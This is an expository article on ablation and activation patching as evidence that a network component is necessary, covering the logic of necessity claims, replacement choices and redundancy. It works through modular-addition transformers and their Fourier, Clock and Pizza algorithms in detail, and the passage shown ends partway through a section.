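# Ablation and activation patching as evidence that a network component is necessary for a computation

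## What removing or replacing a component is meant to show

Ablation and activation patching are experiments that change the activity of a part of a trained neural network. In ablation, the experimenter overwrites that activity with something uninformative, such as zeros, and measures how much worse the network does at a task. In activation patching, the new value comes from running the same network on a different input. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, and many of the field's claims about what a given part does are based on them. Researchers usually reason that if performance collapses when a part is removed, the network needed that part.

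### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. These running vectors form the residual stream. Attention heads carry information in the stream from one position to another. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the vector at a single position by way of many simple units, the neurons. Every head and every MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a plain sum, leaving a rescaling step out of the notation:

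stream after layer L = input vectors + attention outputs of layers 1 to L + MLP outputs of layers 1 to L

Activations are the numbers computed at these places while the network processes an input. They change with the input, whereas the weights are fixed after training. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct answers.

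Because the components' outputs add up, an experimenter can replace one term in the sum with another value and recompute everything downstream. A component can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, a direction in activation space, or a single Fourier frequency in a network that does arithmetic.

### Ablation, noising and denoising

Ablation replaces a component's activity with a value meant to carry no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average activity over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activity on another input drawn at random. Zero is the simplest choice but the hardest to defend because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

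Activation patching also uses a value from another input, but here the experimenter chooses the input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the advantage with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component disturbs whichever of these it handles. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt changes the language but keeps the landmark. If patching a component changes the output, that is evidence that the component handles the difference between the two prompts.

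The standard experiment takes three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The experimenter runs the clean prompt and stores the activations, runs the corrupted prompt and records the output, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one component set to its stored clean value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component's clean activity helps to produce "Paris". Zhang and Nanda score the movement with the logit difference (LD), the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

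share restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference.

In denoising, the experimenter puts a clean value into a corrupted run to see what restores a behaviour. Noising, which Heimersheim and Nanda also call "resample ablation", involves putting a corrupted value into a clean run to see what breaks. The two methods often give different answers.

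### The argument and its weak premise

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) puts the usual inference in a sentence: if removing a head degrades performance, the head "must have been contributing causally". Written out with the premise that the sentence leaves silent, the argument runs:

1. If the computation did not depend on component C, replacing C with an uninformative value would leave performance unchanged.
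2. Performance falls.
3. So the computation depends on C.

The argument that a computation depends on a component C has two premises. The first is that if the computation did not depend on C, replacing C would leave performance unchanged. The second is that replacing C does change performance. The argument is valid, by modus tollens, and the second premise is a measurement, so nearly all the doubt is about the first.

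Premise 1 assumes that the replacement only removes information. Suppose component C outputs the number 5 on every input, and the weights of a later layer have adjusted to that constant during training. C carries no information about the input. But zero ablation changes the 5 to a 0, so the later layer receives a sum unlike anything it received in training, and performance falls. The argument then leads to the false conclusion that the computation depends on information from C. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes the same problem in real transformers, where zeroing an irrelevant component can push relevant components in later layers outside the range of activity they normally receive.

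Mean ablation correctly leaves a component that always outputs 5 unchanged, since its average is also 5. It works less well for a component that outputs either +1 or −1, because the average may be 0, a value the component never normally produces. Resampling uses a value the component does normally produce, but that value carries specific information about the wrong input, and later layers compute with it as though it were right. Li and Janson call this damage spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), and measure it against the constant that raises the network's loss the least. Researchers still disagree about which replacement best imitates pure removal.

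Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the drop from ablating a component with the drop from ablating random components of the same size. If general disruption alone were responsible, the random ablations should do similar damage. If many random ablations fail to reproduce the drop, it is much harder to attribute to general disruption, though the control cannot rule out that later layers are unusually sensitive to this particular component.

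### Inferences that resemble it

A drop in performance after replacing C does not prove that the network runs a suspected algorithm A, even if A would produce that drop, because other algorithms may produce it too. Inferring A from the drop is affirming the consequent (if P then Q; Q; therefore P). For example, when a small network trained on modular addition loses its accuracy after certain sine and cosine components are removed, any algorithm that relies on those components could explain the loss. The result does favour A over algorithms that don't use C, but it can't distinguish A from algorithms that use C in a different way.

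The fallacy gets into papers through their wording and is never stated outright. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns claims about how models explain their own answers, criticises researchers for treating evidence that is merely compatible with a hypothesis, such as a few components carrying most of an ablation effect, as enough to establish it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. One common pattern was to report a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour, meaning the subset of components and connections proposed to produce it. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings. That seems fair, though a reader who takes "the circuit" literally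 still ends up with the wrong belief.

A null result, in which replacing C changes nothing, does not show that the network does not use C. That conclusion would need the converse of premise 1. Premise 1 is that a network can lose an unused component without harm, which leaves open whether it can also lose some components that it does use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes in general terms that redundant pathways can make a used feature dispensable under ablation. Self-repair, in which a behaviour partly survives an ablation because other components contribute differently, can also make a used component look less important than it is.

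A null result can still count against a hypothesis. If algorithm A predicts that ablating component C will reduce performance, and performance doesn't drop, A is wrong. This is modus tollens applied to the algorithm, and it is the most logically straightforward use of ablation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, urged the field towards this sort of test, arguing that work on single neurons and on saliency maps (pictures of which parts of an input matter) had relied on intuition and in some cases had misled people. The test only works if A really does predict the drop. "The network computes the answer through C" predicts one only if nothing else can stand in for C, and a defender of A can always claim afterwards that another component took over. Researchers therefore have to fix the prediction beforehand, including what the hypothesis says about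 backups. *What Would Falsify It?* similarly requires researchers to choose the site of an intervention before they see any outcomes.

### When two parts share the work

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show how much can depend on the way components combine. Components X and Y feed a third component, Z, and only Z affects the output. X and Y are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted prompt. In one version Z needs both inputs (AND), and in the other either input is enough (OR).

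| Experiment | Z = X AND Y | Z = X OR Y |
|---|---|---|
| Noise X in the clean run | 0 AND 1 = 0, behaviour lost | 0 OR 1 = 1, no change |
| Noise X and Y together | 0 AND 0 = 0, behaviour lost | 0 OR 0 = 0, behaviour lost |
| Denoise X in the corrupted run | 1 AND 0 = 0, no change | 1 OR 0 = 1, behaviour restored |
| Denoise X and Y together | 1 AND 1 = 1, behaviour restored | 1 OR 1 = 1, behaviour restored |

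An experimenter who noises only single components finds X and Y in the AND version but misses both in the OR version. Denoising single components gives the opposite result. Both methods find Z in both versions, because everything passes through it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add an ADDER gate, in which X and Y each contribute part of a total, and test the scheme on connections inside the language model GPT-2 small. They label a connection AND if only a noising search finds it, OR if only a denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do. Then they remove one or two connections into the same component and measure how far the output distribution shifts. Removing two AND connections shifts it about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections shifts it clearly more than removing one. Removing a single OR connection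 does little, but the labelling nearly guarantees this, since a connection is labelled OR only if the noising search misses it. The AND result is more informative because the labelling didn't guarantee it.

Redundancy also makes circuits unstable. A search that deletes connections one at a time will drop the first of two interchangeable connections and keep the second, which now matters, so the order of testing determines which one is in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five language models, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but in every model except the smallest, a core shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance, and the tests found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things. A connection's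 absence from a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it.

Single-component experiments have a more general blind spot, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out exactly. Summarise the output of an upstream component by a number a and that of a downstream component by a number b, and suppose that b normally follows a along a line, b = ma + k. Patching the upstream component moves the pair along that line. Patching the downstream component changes b and leaves a at its clean value, a₀. No other states are within reach of single-component patching. Now take any theory of how the output depends on a and b, and add to it a multiple of

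g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − k)

The extra term is zero in every state tested, so the old and new theories fit the single-component data equally well. Their predictions can differ by any amount when both components are changed together.

In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single-component patching was never completely uninformative within the class of theories that Kadu and colleagues tested. In 171 of those runs, however, a term like g was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both components at once. The interaction can also be small. For one pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its usual size, a result they call exploratory. It suggests that separate measurements sometimes add up well enough, but checking this requires patching both components.

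### Necessary and sufficient

A component is necessary for a behaviour if replacing the component destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that component stays intact, or returns when the experimenter restores only that component. Necessity is relative to a stated replacement, metric and set of inputs, and sufficiency is relative to a stated background. In the AND version above, X and Y are each necessary, but neither is sufficient. In the OR version, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, but the pair is necessary.

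Whether a component is sufficient depends on the state of the rest of the network, as another invented case from Heimersheim and Nanda illustrates. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary. Denoising shows that the neuron is sufficient on its own, because its stored clean value already includes the head's contribution. If the experimenter instead corrupts every connection outside the neuron, including those that feed it, the same neuron gets the wrong inputs and the model does not recover "Prize".

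In practice necessity comes in degrees. Barez and colleagues score it as

necessity = 1 − (average performance with the component replaced) / (average performance of the intact network)

so a logit difference that falls from 4 to 1 gives 0.75. The score is silent about content. As *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns, necessity does not identify what information a component carries or why the model needs it.

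Joshi and colleagues use a stricter standard. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, that the output would have been different without the component. An average effect over many prompts does not establish this, because averages can hide individual cases. Experimenters can easily supply part of the missing evidence by rerunning the network on the same prompt with the component replaced. They must still define "without the component" by specifying what goes in its place and what stays fixed.

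The choice of replacement can change whether a component counts as necessary. The component that always outputs 5 is necessary under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. The metric also matters. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The choice of inputs matters too. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish the two leaders, but miss any that would produce a country's name for either. A claim that a component is necessary is therefore incomplete without the replacement, the metric and the set of inputs used to test it.

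## Removing sine and cosine components from a network that adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that adds two whole numbers and outputs the remainder after division by 113. They proposed an exact algorithm for what the network had learned, then tested the proposal by removing parts of the network's activity. The network is a good first case for the argument from ablation because it has only 12,769 possible inputs (113 × 113 pairs), and the proposed algorithm is specific enough that we can predict which removals will harm performance.

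### The network and its training

The network adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). It receives three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and at the equals sign it produces one logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It has a single layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. They tested it on the remaining pairs.

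The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". By the end of training the loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which means the network gave the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998. Uniform guessing among 113 answers would give a loss of ln 113 = 4.73. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, reran the released network on all 12,769 pairs and found no errors.

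### The proposed algorithm

The algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues call Fourier multiplication, adds angles instead of numbers. It represents each number a as an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding 113 to a number turns its angle through exactly k full turns, back to where it started. So a + b and its remainder modulo 113 have the same angle, and the network doesn't have to divide to find the remainder.

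The steps are as follows.

1. The embedding, which gives each input token its vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a few frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

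For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can compute cos(w(a+b−c)) by multiplying cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) by fixed weights and adding the results. It then sums cos(w(a+b−c)) over its frequencies w to get the logit for c.

The cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c, so the right answer gets the highest logit. With only one frequency, its lead is narrow. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 still scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two cosines separates it clearly from the right answer. This network uses five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

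### The removals and their results

Nanda and colleagues intervened on the MLP's neurons and on the logits. To remove a frequency from the logits, they wrote the logits as a sum of sine and cosine waves in a and b, set the chosen waves to zero, and recomputed the loss.

| Intervention | Place | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted polynomials | neurons | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
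| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms in each neuron | neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten key directions | neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten key directions | neurons | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies | logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Nanda and colleagues also deleted frequencies from the logits one at a time. Deleting any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, and deleting any of the other 51 did not. If low loss did not depend on frequency 14, one of the five, deleting it would have left the loss unchanged. By the argument from ablation, then, low loss depends on frequency 14. The researchers conclude that the five are "indeed necessary components of the transformer".

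The first premise is usually the weak one, but it is fairly safe at the logits because there is no later layer to receive unfamiliar input. Each of these waves also averages to zero over all the input pairs, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same here. The 51 harmless deletions are weaker evidence than they seem, because those waves are almost absent from the logits and deleting them changes very little. The kind of control that Barez and colleagues recommend would remove something as large as a key frequency.

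Deleting everything in the logits except the five key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. If low loss needed anything else in the logits, the deletion would have raised the loss. So the five frequencies are sufficient for low loss, and the rest of the logits is unnecessary.

The "ten key directions" are directions in the space of neuron activity, one cosine and one sine direction for each key frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss, so the output does not need neuron activity outside them. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, which shows that the output depends on them. The weights made both results likely, because the map from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of these ten directions. The remainder is under 0.55% of the map's total size, so other neuron activity can hardly affect the logits. The ablation confirms that the output does not need this small remainder.

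The polynomial test checks whether a simple description of the neurons leaves out anything the network needs. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy, so the network depends very little on the unexplained part. In a stricter version, Nanda and colleagues kept only the terms that step 2 of the algorithm should produce, and the loss fell by 77%.

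These percentages describe changes in a tiny loss, so the 70% fall raises the probability of the right answer by less than two parts in ten million. Nanda and colleagues also accept some increases as harmless. Zeroing the skip connection around the MLP, the path by which the residual stream bypasses it, nearly quadrupled the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, but they ignored the connection because accuracy was unchanged and the loss was still minute. That is reasonable, but it shows that researchers must decide how large a rise in loss counts before they can use one to judge whether a component is necessary.

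### Necessary for low loss, unnecessary for the right answer

A smaller example shows how much the verdict depends on the metric. Suppose a network adds modulo 7 using frequencies 1 and 2, and computes exactly

logit(c) = 5 × [cos(2π(a+b−c)/7) + cos(4π(a+b−c)/7)]

The right answer to 5 + 4 is 2. With both frequencies, the logit for 2 is 5 × (1 + 1) = 10, and the next-highest logits, for 1 and 3, are 5 × (0.623 − 0.223) = 2.00. If an experimenter deletes frequency 2, the logit for 2 falls to 5 and those for 1 and 3 rise to 5 × 0.623 = 3.12, so the right answer still has the highest logit. Deleting frequency 1 instead gives the same values, except that the next-highest logits are for 5 and 6. The results are the same for other input pairs because the logits depend only on a + b − c.

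| Frequencies left | Right logit | Best wrong logit | Probability of right answer | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 | 100% |
| Only one of them | 5 | 3.12 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | ln 7 = 1.95 | 14% (a guess) |

Each frequency is necessary for low loss, since deleting either one multiplies the loss by nearly 400. But the network can still answer correctly with just one of them, and accuracy suffers only when both are deleted. This is because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, and after one deletion the right answer's logit still leads by 1.9, down from 8.0.

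Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found the same gap in trained networks. One of their networks, an MLP that adds modulo 97, kept its test accuracy when they removed all but the strongest 65 of the 128 directions in its first weight matrix. They needed at least 122 directions to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values.

The clearest demonstration with frequencies comes from a replication in a different architecture. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which reads its tokens one at a time and updates a single hidden vector, to add modulo 113. It too learned a Fourier solution, with six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Rangamani deleted frequencies from the unembedding, the final weight matrix that turns the hidden vector into logits, and measured accuracy. Deleting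 any single frequency left accuracy between 99.4% and 100%. Deleting them cumulatively gave a very different result:

| Frequencies deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.885% (chance) |

Each frequency adds to the right answer's lead, and accuracy falls once too little of the lead is left. An experimenter who deleted one frequency at a time and looked only at accuracy would therefore have wrongly concluded that none of them mattered. The last frequency on its own gives the right answer only 6.2% of the time, so the network cannot rely on just any one of them. One frequency was enough in the modulo-7 example because the arithmetic was exact and there were few answers to separate. With 113 answers, a single cosine puts the right answer ahead of the next-highest answer by only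 0.0015 of the wave's height, and small irregularities in a trained network can easily reverse that lead.

### Losses worse than guessing

A network with no information about the answer can get a loss of 4.73 by assigning every answer equal probability. Removing the ten key directions gave a higher loss, 5.27. Nanda and colleagues also trained four other networks from different random starting weights, and deleting all the key frequencies from their logits gave losses of 6.5, 6.7, 6.8 and 11. The remaining activity must therefore favour particular wrong answers, though the key frequencies outweigh it in the intact network. This also fits the finding that deleting everything except the key frequencies improves the loss.

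Ablations of the attention layer produce much larger excesses. When Nanda and colleagues set the output of all the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3. Information about a and b reaches the equals sign only through the heads, so without them the network must give the same 113 logits for every input. Losing all information about the input accounts for a loss of 4.73. The other 19.6 or so arises because the MLP receives an input unlike any in training, and the network then assigns high probability to the same answer every time.

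Zeroing the skip connection around the heads raised the loss to 19.1, and Nanda and colleagues call this connection crucial. According to their equations, however, it carries the same vector at the equals sign on every input, the sum of the vectors for the equals sign and its position. Like the imaginary component that always outputs 5, it is necessary under zero ablation but not under mean ablation.

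A loss above 4.73 is therefore a sign that the intervention did more than remove information. The conclusion about the key frequencies still holds, because even a rise from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.73 would be a severe loss of performance. But the size of the rise is a poor guide to how much information a component carried. The network whose loss reached 11 did not necessarily depend on its key frequencies more than the one whose loss reached 6.5.

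### Following the algorithm through training

Nanda and colleagues turned two of the removals into measures they could apply throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant term remain in the logits, and it indicates how well the generalising algorithm would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five key frequencies are removed. This should barely affect a memorised solution, which should be spread thinly over many frequencies, but it should make a network that uses Fourier multiplication do much worse.

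| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The main result, in the middle row, is that excluded loss rose for thousands of epochs while the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. By the argument from ablation, the network's answers on the training pairs had come to depend on the key frequencies long before it did well on new pairs. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the algorithm forms gradually, and that the jump comes when weight decay removes the memorised solution, which needs larger weights. A network they trained without weight decay did not grok, and its excluded loss did not rise. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes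 similar pruning in a network that adds modulo 23, where weight decay removes noisy extra frequencies from an early, imprecise Fourier solution.

Later measurements suggest that the last two phases, formation and cleanup, overlap. Fuentes and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the same network's logits the five key frequencies explain. The share rose from 2.8% at epoch 2,400 to 97% at epoch 40,000, with the climb from 10% to 90% falling between epochs 5,400 and 11,400. Accuracy on unseen pairs was already 51% at epoch 9,400, when cleanup supposedly begins. These figures don't contradict the account of Nanda and colleagues, since the share can rise either because the key frequencies grow or because the memorised remainder shrinks. Mehendale and Chopra add that some of the cleanup comes after the jump in test accuracy. In their transformers, the number of directions in use in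 the MLP's input weights fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, and forcing those weights to use few directions from the start never made grokking come sooner on average.

Both measures require the key frequencies of the finished network. Barez and colleagues describe this as typical of such measures, which researchers derive from the completed mechanism and then apply to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues mention in a footnote that, for modular addition, one can avoid this problem by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest, but they still could not predict when the jump would come. The early signal may also be specific to the task. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted restricted loss to networks that judge whether two numbers are both odd or both even. It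 began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did, in a setting where one example network took more than 9,000 epochs to generalise.

### What the logits leave open about earlier layers

Deleting frequency 14 from the logits shows that the output needs a wave of that frequency. It does not show how the network made the wave. Any pattern of answers is a sum of waves, including a plain lookup table. A table that gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to the other 112 is equal to

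(1/113) × [1 + 2 × the sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) for k = 1 to 56]

This lookup table contains all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. The ablations rule it out, because deleting 51 of the frequencies would make its output much worse, but they don't rule out a table whose entries happen to be sums of five cosines. A network that looked up its answers in such a table would pass every test at the logits without multiplying anything.

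Removing frequencies nearer the input gives some of the missing evidence. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) did this in networks that add modulo 31, which has 15 frequencies. They ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then removed either the strongest ones or a random selection. Test accuracy fell to 44% when they removed the strongest four, compared with 83% when they removed four at random. With eight removed, it fell to 6% for the strongest and 44% for a random selection. The comparison if anything understates the difference, since a random selection will usually include some strong frequencies. These networks were MLPs without attention, so the result does not transfer directly to the transformer, but it shows that they depend on particular frequencies from the first layer onwards.

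Removals in earlier layers are harder to interpret, however. Rangamani could delete a single frequency cleanly only at the unembedding, where deletion reveals the least about the mechanism. In earlier layers, deleting the parts of the weights associated with one frequency also weakened other frequencies, so a drop in accuracy could not be attributed to one frequency alone.

The transformer's embedding contains six strong frequencies, the five key ones and frequency 31. Fuentes and colleagues found that the directions that would carry frequency 31 from the neurons to the logits are much weaker than those for the key frequencies. A researcher who examined only the embedding would have proposed an algorithm with six frequencies and been wrong about one. The fact that a network contains a component is therefore not evidence that the network uses it. Deleting frequency 31 from the logits does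 no harm, but this does not prove that frequency 31 is unused in the embedding, because the logits contain almost none of it to delete. Testing that would require removing it from the embedding itself.

### Why the ablations needed support

The ablations alone don't show that the network uses Fourier multiplication, because other procedures can end in the same cosines. Nanda and colleagues use the ablations to check an explanation for which they had three other kinds of evidence, each about a different part of the computation from input to output.

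The first evidence was that the embedding, attention patterns, neurons and logits all vary periodically as a and b change, with the same few frequencies recurring throughout. This would be surprising if the network were looking up memorised answers, but it does not establish what the network does with these periodic signals.

The weights give more exact evidence. If step 2 of the algorithm is right, the neuron activity that feeds the cosine part of the output at frequency 14 should contain cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) in equal amounts with opposite signs. Nanda and colleagues measured coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6. A single wave, 44.1 × cos(w(a+b)), accounted for 93.2% of the variation in that activity, and the figure ranged from 93.5% to 98.2% for the other nine directions. Far fewer rival procedures would lead to this match between coefficients than to a rise in loss after an ablation.

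The third kind of evidence comes from individual heads and neurons. How much each head attends to a rather than b closely follows a wave of one frequency. Two of the heads carry information mostly at the same frequency as their attention, so weighting that information by the attention produces the products that step 2 requires. The neurons also fall into groups by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affect the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

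The combined evidence is much stronger than the ablations alone. Nanda and colleagues also found variants of the algorithm in every network that generalised after they trained it with weight decay, including two-layer networks and networks trained with other moduli. The fit varied between networks, however. In one trained on 80% of the pairs, cosines at its two key frequencies explained only 64% of the variation in the logits, compared with 95% in the main network.

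The multiplication in step 2 is the least settled part. Its products appear in the neurons, but more than one arrangement of heads and neurons could produce them, and researchers have since proposed rival accounts. Even in the original network, the match with exact multiplication holds only for the inputs it was trained on. Fuentes and colleagues fed the network values between the 113 whole numbers, one frequency at a time. Exact multiplication would only rotate and rescale a small circle of such inputs. The network's MLP generally stretched the circle into an ellipse and sometimes also flipped it over. At frequency 42, it flipped the circle at about 21% of the points they sampled.

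## One task, several proposed mechanisms

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several descriptions of how a network gets from the sines and cosines of a and b to the remainder of a + b. The descriptions differ in the intermediate arithmetic, but in all of them the network makes its logits from waves at a few key frequencies, so they all predict that deleting those waves will make the network fail.

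### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network of Nanda and colleagues. The other had constant attention, so it could do little more than add the two inputs' vectors before passing the sum to the MLP. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, with the number *a* at the point (cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 for some integer *k*.

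"Clock" is their name for the Fourier multiplication algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. It multiplies the coordinates of a and b, which puts every pair with the same sum at the same point on the circle, (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))). The logit for c is cos(w(a+b−c)).

The "Pizza" averages the two points instead. By the standard formulas for adding two cosines or two sines, their midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

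This has half the angle that the network needs, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. On an ordinary clock face, where each hour is 30°, 2 + 3 and 11 + 6 both make 5. The midpoint of 2 and 3 lies at 75°, at 0.97 of the radius. The midpoint of 11 and 6 lies at 255°, at only 0.26 of the radius. The two midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides, like points in two facing slices of a pizza. Doubling either angle gives 150° (after removing a full turn from 510°), which is where 5 sits. If the network doubles the angle and keeps the length, the logit becomes

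logit(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The Pizza's logit is the Clock's logit with an extra factor. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values. An MLP with ReLU neurons can compute these easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

The Pizza algorithm does badly on numbers that sit opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and the network needs circles of other frequencies to get those pairs right.

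### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues measured the gradient of a logit with respect to each input's vector, which lists how fast the logit changes with each coordinate. A Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so its gradients with respect to a's vector and b's vector are identical. In an exact Clock, the gradients are (cos(w(c−b)), sin(w(c−b))) and (cos(w(c−a)), sin(w(c−a))), which differ by the angle w(a−b). Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the Clock's two gradients, it averages 0 over all pairs of a and b. Zhong and colleagues call this average similarity gradient symmetricity.

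Their other measure, distance irrelevance, uses the logit of the correct answer. In a Pizza with one circle, this logit is proportional to |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so it depends on the distance a − b, but in a Clock it doesn't depend on the distance. They took the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same distance, averaged it over distances, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. Pizzas typically score below 0.4 and Clocks above it.

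| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

Constant attention nearly guarantees symmetric gradients, so the gradient symmetry of 99.37% rules out the Clock but is not evidence for the Pizza over other procedures that start from the sum of the vectors. The ordinary transformer may not be a pure Clock, because its gradient symmetry of 33.36% is well above the 0 of an exact Clock.

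The best evidence for the Pizza algorithm came from keeping only one circle in the embedding. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at particular distances a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the resulting logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. This experiment is itself an ablation, since it removes all the other circles. It can distinguish the algorithms because Zhong and colleagues looked at which pairs the network got wrong as well as how many.

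### The MLP as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues knew that the MLP doubled the angle because they had checked its output on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how it does so. They studied constant-attention transformers that add modulo 59, with 512 neurons each. Nearly every neuron works at one main frequency, and its input and output weights are waves with particular phases, or sideways shifts. If the input phase is φ, the output phase is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, the neuron adds this to the logit for c:

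ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

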